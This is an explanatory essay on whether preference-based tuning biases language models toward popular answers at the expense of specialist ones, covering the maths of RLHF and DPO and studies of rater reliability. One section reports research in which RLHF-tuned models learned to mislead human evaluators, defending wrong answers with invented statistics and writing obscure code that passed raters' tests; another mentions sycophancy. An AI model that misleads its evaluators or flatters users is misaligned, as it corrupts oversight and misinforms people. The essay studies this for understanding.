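# Does preference-based tuning push language models toward popular answers and weaken their answers to specialist questions?

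## How preference-based tuning works and what the claim says

Preference-based tuning is a stage in building chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers start with a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. They collect pairs of answers to the same question, have someone pick the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, define the method by its use of explicit preference signals "rather than likelihood alone". Likelihood measures how well a model predicts existing text.

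A common complaint about preference-based tuning is that most of the people who compare answers are not physicians or statisticians, so they reward the answers most people would like, and the answers a specialist would need become rarer. Each part of this complaint corresponds to a step in the training, and most of those steps have exact definitions.

### From predicting text to answering questions

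Training begins with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text, mostly from the web. It does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows how the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives George W. Bush, then goes on to mention Jeb Bush, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that has been through the later training stages, answers with Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

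Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating example answers, with the same next-word objective as before. SFT doesn't teach it which of two decent answers is better.

Comparisons carry that information, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The complaint arises because choosing between two answers takes less training than writing a good one, so developers can hire people with less training to do it. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard, used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the final stage.

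### Comparison pairs and the reward model

A comparison pair consists of a prompt x and two answers, y₁ and y₂. A rater picks one of the answers. In the standard set-up, the dataset records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer for each comparison, but not the rater's reason or profession.

To turn these picks into a training signal, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

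P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ as an answer to x. The score r(x, y) is a single number for each answer y to each prompt x, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, because the log-odds of preferring y₁ equal r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to prefer either answer. With a gap of 1, the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%.

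The formula assigns each answer a single strength and treats disagreement among raters as noise. A 70–30 split between two answers therefore produces the same gap in strength whether every rater would choose the first answer 70% of the time, or 70% of raters would always choose it and the rest never would.

The reward model computes r. Developers usually make it from the SFT model by adding a small final layer that outputs one number. They then train it to make the recorded picks as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ converts a gap in scores into a probability. The finished reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. This is necessary because the next stage generates thousands of new answers.

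### The penalty for drifting, and where training ends up

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities toward the answers with high scores. The scores are trustworthy only for text that resembles what the raters compared, so developers charge a price for moving away from the starting point. The objective is:

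maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the language model being trained, and E is the average over prompts and the answers π gives to them. The reference model, π_ref, is the model this stage starts from, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are; here it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over π's answers. The weight β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π_ref. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also keeps answers varied and stops the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

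This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Divide the objective by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum, and what remains is the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Move r/β inside the logarithm. Apart from a term that π cannot affect, the expression is now the KL divergence between π and a reweighted version of the reference model, with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible π is therefore the reweighted reference model itself:

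π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words: the probability that the ideally tuned model gives answer y to prompt x equals the probability that the reference model gives it, times a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Z(x) is the sum of those products over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Writers often drop it and put ∝, "proportional to", in place of the equals sign:

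π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

When β is large, all the factors are close to 1, so the tuned model stays close to the reference model, while a small β turns modest differences in score into large differences in probability.

The reference model's habits survive in the result. An answer that it rarely gives needs a higher score to come out on top than an answer that it gives often. An answer to which it assigns no probability at all stays at zero whatever the raters think, since no finite score can bring it back, as Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* Preference-based tuning can promote a specialist's answer only if the earlier stages have left some of it there to promote. (Real training runs also only approximate the formula. It describes the target, and a finite run may stop some way short of it.)

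Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimal model to express the reward scores in terms of that model.

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer, but it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the pairs, raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the reference model and lowering the rejected one's. The training of Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 included DPO or a variant of it. To the extent that the complaint is about the optimum, it applies to both DPO and RLHF.

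### AI judges and automatic checks

In some pipelines, another language model replaces the human rater. It picks the better answer by following a rubric, a written list of criteria, and people only write the rubric. The rest of the process is the same, so the complaint still applies, and switching to an AI rater may not help much. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), a study of the one-word answers of 105 language models, cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which AI judges and reward models preferred the outputs that models most commonly produce.

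Verifiable rewards are a bigger departure, because a program checks the answer and rewards correctness, regardless of how many raters would have liked it. Lambert contrasts two prompts. One asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics, which has no definitive right answer, so scoring a reply means weighing its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. The other asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a script extracts the final number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. For code, the script runs the program on known cases. Many of these training runs, including Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1, also drop the KL penalty, so the formula for π* does not describe them.

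Current assistants mix these methods. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1 combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with preference reward models for general use. By 2026 several developers were training separate models for different domains and then merging them into one. Kimi K3 was made from nine such models, and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten. The complaint applies mainly to answers that automatic checks don't cover, including most explanation and advice.

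### The complaint as an argument

Laid out in order, the complaint has five steps:

1. Many raters cannot recognise the best answer to a specialist question, meaning a question whose best answer only someone with training in the field can reliably pick out.
2. These non-specialist raters favour familiar text.
3. Pooling, the combining of many raters' judgements into one reward, lets them outvote the raters who know the field.
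4. Optimisation magnifies the winner, so that a modest lead among raters becomes a large lead in the model's answers.
5. Answers to specialist questions therefore get worse.

If raters who cannot tell two answers apart pick at random, their votes cancel over many comparisons, and the few who can tell decide the ranking. Ignorance alone therefore weakens the signal but does not reverse it. The signal reverses only if the non-specialist raters share a lean toward the worse answer, and the argument relies on their preference for familiar text to provide that lean.

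No one disputes that developers pool raters' preferences. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe the standard reward model as the product of aggregated pairwise preferences from many crowdworkers. They see a conflict between reinforcement learning theory, which assumes clearly defined goals, and the reduction of many people's desires to one function. Voting theory can help interpret the pooled score. One candidate is the Borda count, a rule that ranks options by how they fare on average against the others. Whether specialist raters are outvoted depends on how many there are and how consistently each side votes.

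Preference-based tuning can magnify the lead of a correct answer as readily as that of a mediocre one, and Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to make use of this. They argue that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. They also want a coding assistant to favor the rare high-quality code in its training data over the common mistakes. On their account, a base model repeats popular errors about as often as its training text does, and preference comparisons correct this by picking out better answers. Critics who say that tuning favors popular answers accept this mechanism but deny that raters can pick out the better ones.

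*PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised fine-tuning, shows the mechanism at work on traits that non-specialists can easily see. People consistently preferred the models that had gone through preference tuning. Those models wrote longer replies and, on a scale from 1 to 10, scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking than models without the tuning. These results fit the complaint, but specificity also rose by 0.46, which would be unexpected if raters simply rewarded bland answers.

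The conclusion is ambiguous because "worse" can mean worse than the same model's answers before preference-based tuning, or worse than the answers it would have given if specialists had done the rating. A model can improve on the first measure and still fall well short on the second. Karouzos and colleagues report that earlier work found losses of the first kind, in which preference tuning reduced helpfulness outside the domain of the training data. But that finding is about unfamiliar subject matter, and raters' ignorance is only one possible cause of it.

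### Three meanings of "popular"

An answer can be popular because it appears often in text, because people often give it when asked, or because raters often choose it over another answer shown beside it. People who complain that tuning favors popular answers tend to switch between these meanings, but the most popular answer can differ depending on which one is used, even for trivial questions.

Parikh asked 105 models to name an item in each of 96 categories, such as trees, tools and vegetables. In only 14 of the 96 categories, the models' most common answer was also the one that appears most often in ordinary text, out of all those any model gave. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", yet "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers and "potato" only 4 out of 828. The models weren't reproducing what people say either. Parikh had the full distribution of first answers from American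 undergraduates around 2004 for 14 categories, and the models' top answer matched the students' in 5 of them. When asked for a country, two thirds of the students named the United States, but the models did so in only 2 of 820 answers. Naming a vegetable is very different from answering a specialist question, and Parikh collected no ratings. Still, critics who say that models give "the popular answer" need to specify which kind of popularity they mean.

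Yuan and colleagues distinguish the answers people write from the answers they choose. Someone may write a brief, informal reply to a question and yet want an assistant to be patient and thorough. To test this, they scored how human an answer looks by its probability under a model they had fitted to human-written answers, relative to its probability under an ordinary assistant. The score ranked human answers above the assistant's in essentially every case. It predicted raters' choices only weakly, and when the researchers compared answers of similar length, its accuracy was at or below chance.

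They also trained models on human-written answers that carried readers' votes. Some runs weighted all answers equally, some gave more weight to answers readers liked, and some gave more to answers readers disliked. The stronger the weighting, in either direction, the less probability the model assigned to human answers it had not seen. Randomly shuffling the same weights lowered that probability at least as much. A tuned model thus moves away from the spread of human answers simply because training weights some answers more than others. This shift alone is not evidence that the favoured answers are better or worse.

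The complaint directly concerns popularity among raters, because the reward model learns from their choices. The step about familiar text is the empirical claim that raters choose what they have often read, which links this popularity to frequency.

### An example with two answers

Suppose a user asks how to calculate a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) for the true success rate after 0 successes in 20 trials.

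Answer G gives the textbook formula, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed proportion and n is the number of trials. When p = 0, the interval runs from 0 to 0, which would mean that twenty failures prove success is impossible. Answer S gives the exact interval, which runs from 0 to about 17%. Its upper end is the success rate at which twenty failures in a row would still have a 2.5% chance of occurring, found by solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025. A statistician would see at once that G is useless here, but someone who half remembers an introductory course would recognize its formula.

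Ten raters compare the two answers. Eight are non-specialists, who each choose G with probability 0.7, and two are specialists, who each choose S with probability 0.95. The reference model gives G 60% of the time and S the other 40%. A script could check the endpoints of the interval, but we assume nobody has written one, so the reward depends only on the comparisons.

Pooling averages the raters' choices into a score for each whole answer, but it does not average the answers themselves. The mean of G and S would be an interval from 0 to about 8%, which neither method yields and no rater picked. π* gives that interval no probability because the reference model never produces it. A compromise text that states the textbook formula and then warns against using it here would be a third answer with its own score. Tuning would make it more likely only if the reference model sometimes wrote it and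 the raters liked it. If G and S are the only answers available, tuning can only change how the probability is divided between them, and a user who asks once gets one or the other.

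## What raters without specialist knowledge reward

The confidence-interval example assumed that each non-specialist rater picks G, the textbook formula that breaks down at zero successes, 70% of the time. Real raters might pick G about that often for several reasons. Some would not notice that an interval from 0 to 0 is absurd. Some would think G is right because it looks like a page from a statistics course. Others would have no opinion and choose an answer only because the form requires one. Some might also have a good reason to turn down S, the exact method. If a third answer used the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, to say that the success rate is probably below 15%, a reader who needed a rough figure quickly would be right to prefer it to S.

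That reader needs something different from what a statistician needs, so her choice isn't a mistake. But the training data record only her choice, so a developer can't tell her apart from a rater who missed an error. Researchers can better identify misjudgments by giving raters material whose quality the researchers can check. Their studies support the premise that raters often misjudge answers, though lack of time and the answers' confident tone explain at least as much of the problem as raters' lack of specialist training.

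### Who the early raters were

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the people whose preferences trained Anthropic's early assistants. The researchers recruited most of them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest on Upwork, a site for freelancers. At one point about 20 people were producing some 80% of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep by reading the workers' side of the conversations, on the hunch that people who wrote well and raised interesting topics would also judge responses well. They did not filter workers by the quality of their preferences.

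Each worker chatted with a model about a topic of their choice and, at every turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Workers largely decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. The instructions said that lying isn't helpful, but the researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Checking a link takes no professional training, so specialists in a hurry might have made the same choices.

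Researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, when chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor by the standards of similar projects, though they also suspected that they had drawn a poor sample. Yet the largest reward model, trained to predict the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. One would expect this if much of the disagreement was random, because random errors average out over tens of thousands of comparisons. RLHF also raised the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Those scores would probably have fallen if the workers had mainly rewarded popular beliefs.

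Bai and colleagues aimed for tasks that were as familiar as possible because they thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. They expected other techniques to work better for honesty. So they didn't assemble this workforce to judge specialist questions. It was also one company's workforce in 2022, and the raters for assistants in 2026 may differ, since developers can hire specialists for some subjects.

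### Errors that raters miss

Dead links in answers suggest that raters don't check the links. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how much different errors lowered raters' scores. They asked one group of crowdworkers to mark each of 900 texts for ten kinds of error, including repetition, factual mistakes and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models.

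The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how many points each kind of error took off the overall score. Refusals lowered the score the most, while factual errors and misstatements of information in the request lowered it by much less. Some of this gap may come from noise in the error marks. Like the scores, the marks came from crowdworkers, who agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement). A regression tends to underestimate the weight of an error that is marked inconsistently, even if the people giving the scores care about it a good deal.

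Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens to errors that raters miss once a model trains on their judgements. They compared the same models before and after RLHF on two tasks where they could establish the right answer.

In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question, and two possible answers, then picked one answer and argued for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had already determined the right answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

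The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better reply. The other used a reward model fitted to judgements of answers and arguments by people who were told to do their best and had no time limit. For programming, there were too few human judgements, so the researchers instead gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. Passing the two easiest tests predicted human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdict predicted another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

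New raters then judged the outputs without knowing which model had produced them. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes per answer. For the programming task, they hired ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own test cases. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct verdicts.

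| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, untimed judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In one case, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than guessing at random. The raters did not put in less effort after tuning. Those doing the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after tuning, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

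The raters' comments partly explain this. On the reading task, the model defended wrong answers badly before RLHF, sometimes starting with one option and ending with the other. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong option and backed it with invented statistics that looked authoritative. The tuned model's programs were harder to read, so raters had to rely on running tests, and an incorrect program could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote. In one example, only the tuned model's program passed the rater's tests, even though it passed just 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the untuned model's program passed 58.3%.

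Wen and colleagues also ran RLHF with true correctness as the reward. This time the models did become more accurate, and their mistakes misled raters far less often. The problem therefore came from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

This experiment is weaker evidence about non-specialist raters than it first seems. The people who judged Python programs had Python experience. On the reading task, the passage contained all the necessary knowledge, but raters had three minutes to read what would take most people fifteen. Competent people therefore missed errors under time pressure, and a model learned to produce the kind of errors they miss. People who knew less would be unlikely to have done better, but Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' ability, which they list as a limitation.

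Giving raters more time may not be enough. Accepted wrong answers rose by roughly 24 points whether the reward model was built on untimed judgements or on Chatbot Arena votes. However, the untimed judges had seen only arguments by people and GPT-4, never the tuned model's own. All the models in the study had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the programming reward only imitated human raters. The direction of the effect is worth taking seriously, but the percentages can't be assumed to apply to an assistant of 2026.

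### Judging by manner

Raters who can't check an answer can still judge it by its tone, length and vocabulary. Hosking and colleagues noticed this in an attention check, which used texts that answered a different request from the one on the screen. Raters correctly marked these texts down for relevance. They also marked them down for factual accuracy, although a text about the wrong subject can be true and the instructions had told them to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that raters first form an overall impression, which then affects how they judge each separate error.

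To find out what shapes the impression, the three researchers instructed the models to answer in one of four ways: cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic; with authority, as if very knowledgeable; in short words, as if talking to a child; or in long words and technical terms, as if an expert. Crowdworkers who didn't know about the instructions then marked errors and gave overall scores, as before. Since the instructions might also change how many errors the answers actually contained, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

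Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was largest for the assertive answers. For the cautious answers the two groups even moved in opposite directions. Compared with answers written without any special instruction, crowdworkers thought the cautious ones contained more factual errors, and the researchers found that they contained fewer. (The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers left refusals out of this comparison, because the cautious instruction had raised them from 3.5% of answers to 24%.)

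Raters who trust a confident answer more than a hesitant one will favour the worse answer whenever the hesitation was warranted. Specialist answers are often hesitant for good reason, because specialists know the exceptions in their field. For preference-based tuning to weaken these answers, raters would have to share a bias against them, and a preference for confidence is closer to such a bias than a failure to notice errors is.

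Answers full of long words and technical terms, however, got slightly higher overall scores than the plain ones, and the researchers' own check found fewer factual errors in them. Overall scores correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68) and perceived complexity (0.53), although Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run either way, since people may find an answer confident because they think it is good. The crowdworkers in this study seem to have liked answers that sounded expert, whether or not they were, which does not fit the complaint that raters want something homely and familiar.

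The "experts" here had written the study themselves, so they knew what they were testing, and they admit that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The texts were also everyday ones, such as product descriptions. A rater who overlooks a false claim in a product description might be more careful with an answer about drug interactions or doses.

Reward models can learn the same preference. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on comparisons written by people, and it chose the better reply 86% of the time. It made three mistakes with high confidence, and in each the better reply admitted ignorance while the worse one was polished and subtly misleading. In the worst case, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits not knowing and suggests a web search. The other explains the Electoral College fluently but gives the number of electors as 270 (there are 538, and 270 are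 needed to win). The reward model strongly preferred the fluent reply. Anthropic researchers had written that reply, and the reward model had been trained only on text by language models, so Bai and colleagues think the unfamiliar source may partly explain the mistake. Some users might also not have wanted a reply that told them to look it up.

A flattering answer doesn't need an impressive tone, because it agrees with what the user already believes. Wen and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people approve flawed answers when the answers are sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. The sycophancy scores in *PRISM-X* fit this, although the models that people preferred there also differed in other ways. The effect could be worse on specialist questions, because someone without training in a field is more likely to start from a common misconception.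 For that person, the flattering answer will often be the popular mistake.

### Picks with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that raters always have a view, even a mistaken one. The discussion so far has assumed that they do. The paper starts from survey research. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave what looked like random answers. They had no opinion but replied because they were asked. Survey researchers call such replies non-attitudes, and found that the distribution of answers changes sharply when a questionnaire offers "I don't know".

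Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same inconsistency in two existing collections of ratings. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in about 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater saw the same exchange three times (a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot asks how it can help) and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a request was, the scores differed by that much in 36% of cases, though the researchers used a looser standard of similarity. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

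They then sorted 44 PRISM cases in which identical exchanges got very different scores by likely cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no real opinion. Another 14 looked like opinions formed on the spot, which could vary with what came to mind. One person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find balanced one day and evasive another. These shares describe only ratings that were already inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

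A non-specialist who has to choose between G and S may well have no real opinion, like Converse's respondents. Random choices would cancel out, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency they found leans in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the requests. Part of this could be arithmetic, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. We also can't infer from leniency about harm which of two statistical methods a puzzled rater would favor. Non-attitudes are therefore a good reason to expect a weak signal on specialist questions, but so far they give little reason to expect that the signal will be reversed.

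Developers can collect some information about how firmly a rater holds a view. Bai and colleagues let workers mark how strong their preference was and discarded comparisons with the weakest mark. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength from indirect clues, such as how quickly a rater decided, since quick picks tend to be firm. Because some people decide faster than others, the method compares times only within similar groups, such as one rater's own picks. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data.

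However, raters can firmly prefer a wrong answer. On Wen and colleagues' reading task, RLHF increased the number of wrong answers that raters accepted with full confidence. Giving firm picks more weight would help when raters are indifferent but do harm when a persuasive answer has fooled them.

### Specialists and non-specialists on the same material

The studies above compare raters' judgments with the truth or with the researchers' judgments. Having specialists and non-specialists rate the same things is a better way to test whether training in a field makes the difference. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, using 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers answered 21 questions about the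 conversations, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions or gave unasked-for advice.

The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The median kappa across questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts. (The study's discussion section gives the second figure as 0.20, but the median of the values listed for each question is 0.33.) On all but one question, crowdworkers agreed with experts less than experts typically agreed with one another.

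The crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Of the replies that experts considered dismissive, 48% were rated as validating or understanding by at least one crowdworker. No two experts disagreed in this way. For example, one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the other three saw validation, encouragement and understanding respectively. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people without training give credit for good intentions, while experts look at what the message says.

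Averaging ratings does not remove generosity that the raters share. The crowdworkers' averaged ratings were still further from the experts' than the experts' were from one another, and an hour of training did not close the gap for another group. Equal generosity toward every reply doesn't affect a comparison, since a rater who adds a point to both answers still picks the same one. Generosity distorts the comparison when a rater forgives a poor reply more than a good one, because the difference between them shrinks or disappears. The dismissive remarks look like cases of this. The study collected ratings of single conversations rather than choices between answers, so it can't show how often the ranking would change.

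Even among people with advanced degrees, how well a rater knows the topic may matter. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five people with graduate degrees, four of them specialists in computer science, to compare long research reports by AI systems. In one round, four of the five judged reports on questions they considered within or near their expertise. In another, all five judged reports on questions they had written about topics they knew intimately, often from their own research. The scores of a language model acting as judge matched the raters' preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs in the near-expertise round, and on 57.3% of 75 pairs when they knew the topic intimately.

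Hwang and colleagues conclude that a language model can imitate a general researcher's opinion better than a deep specialist's. That is plausible, but the gap was under 8 points, and chance alone would often produce a gap that size on so few pairs. The questions also differed between the rounds, so people with near expertise and people with deep expertise never judged the same reports. A follow-up gives the conclusion some further support. The researchers showed the experts cases where the judge had disagreed with them about which passages were relevant. The experts more often accepted the judge's verdict over their own when they knew the topic less well. When they knew it better, they tended to treat the matter as one on which people may reasonably differ.

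The specialists in the study also disagreed with one another. When two of them judged the same pair of reports, they agreed 55.0% of the time. The figure is low partly because Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement whenever one expert declared a tie and the other did not; with half credit for such cases, agreement rises to 82.9%. Some of the reports were also close in quality. But the experts did apply different standards. One cared most about relevance and coverage, while another put far more weight on whether the citations supported the claims. A developer who replaced every crowdworker with a specialist would still have to combine different standards.

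### When a simpler answer is the better one

The complaint seems most pressing in medical advice, where the needs of specialists and others differ most visibly. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 30 questions from an online forum where people ask doctors for advice and had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each one. Five physicians and ten laypeople then rated all 90 answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential for harm. The laypeople rated how easy an answer was to understand, how much they trusted it, and whether they could act on it.

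The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. If both groups had been choosing between answers for a training set, the laypeople's choices might have been close to random, and the physicians' choices would have decided the ranking. However, laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. With Gemini, laypeople put more trust in the more accurate answers.

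Afolabi and colleagues' description of the two groups as "generally aligned" is hard to assess because the groups rated different qualities, and the laypeople were not asked about accuracy. The sample was small, and the laypeople were young (about 25 on average) and mostly students or graduates. No one in either group said which answer they would choose overall. The ChatGPT result shows a possible conflict between completeness and clarity. Physicians face the same conflict in practice, since a patient who can't follow a complete answer may be worse off with it than with a partial one.

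The empathy study also gives a reason not to treat the specialist's verdict as the truth. In one of its collections, the people who asked for support also rated how understood or cared for the reply made them feel. On the six questions that allowed a comparison, crowdworkers agreed with these ratings more closely than the experts did (median kappas of 0.33 and 0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers and the recipients may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike. But if a comforting message is meant to comfort, the recipient's feelings matter in judging it, even when they conflict with a well-founded theory of empathy.

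Hwang and colleagues conclude from their study that raters should be chosen to fit the purpose. Deep specialists should judge whether a report meets a specialist's standard, while people with broader knowledge may be the better guide to what general readers want. This advice is hard to follow in preference-based tuning because one model serves everyone. A layperson who picks the clearer medical answer is judging soundly what they need, but once that choice enters the training data, it also affects what the model tells a physician, unless the physician's prompt shows who is asking and the reward model was trained on enough similar prompts to learn the difference.

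## Whether raters prefer familiar text

A rater who can't tell which of two answers is better may pick the one that is easier to read because its phrasing and ideas are familiar. If most raters do this, their choices no longer cancel out, and the reward model learns to score familiar text higher. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and describe mathematically how it affects a tuned model. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have often encountered and more readily believe what they can process easily. Their measurements show that raters modestly prefer predictable text, though some of that preference may be a reasonable taste for well-written answers.

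### How the bias sharpens a model

Zhang and colleagues measure how typical an answer is by the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives it. Such a model gives high probability to whatever resembles its training text. They then split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the weight that raters put on typicality. (The full equation also has a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when comparing answers to the same prompt.) If α is positive, raters give the higher reward to the more typical of two equally good answers.

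The ideally tuned model multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β). With the new reward, part of that factor is exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref that was already in the formula gives:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Tuning therefore favors typical answers in two ways. The KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to the reference model, which already tends to produce them, and raters' preferences give them higher rewards.

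Suppose a prompt has three equally good answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the bias, tuning would not change these probabilities, because the answers earn equal rewards. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, and the cubes of the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 78%, 17% and 5%. At γ = 10, the first answer would get more than 99%. Since γ depends on the ratio of α to β, a mild preference for typical text can have a large effect if the penalty for drifting from the reference model is small.

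The derivation uses the same model as the reference for the penalty and as the measure of typicality. In practice, the penalty's reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues measure typicality with a base model. With two different models, the powers no longer combine into a single γ, but the result is similar as long as both models rank the answers in the same order.

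### When one answer is better

Zhang and colleagues apply their result mainly to tasks such as joke writing, where many answers are about equally good and typicality breaks the tie. The complaint about specialist questions concerns a different case, in which one answer is better but rarer.

The formula covers this case too. Suppose the third answer in the example is better than the other two by one point of reward, with β at 0.5 and α at 1, so that γ is again 3. Without typicality bias, tuning would raise this answer's share from 20% to 65%. With the bias, its share rises only to 28%, and the most typical answer still leads with 59%. If the gap is two points, the better answer's share rises to 74% even with the bias.

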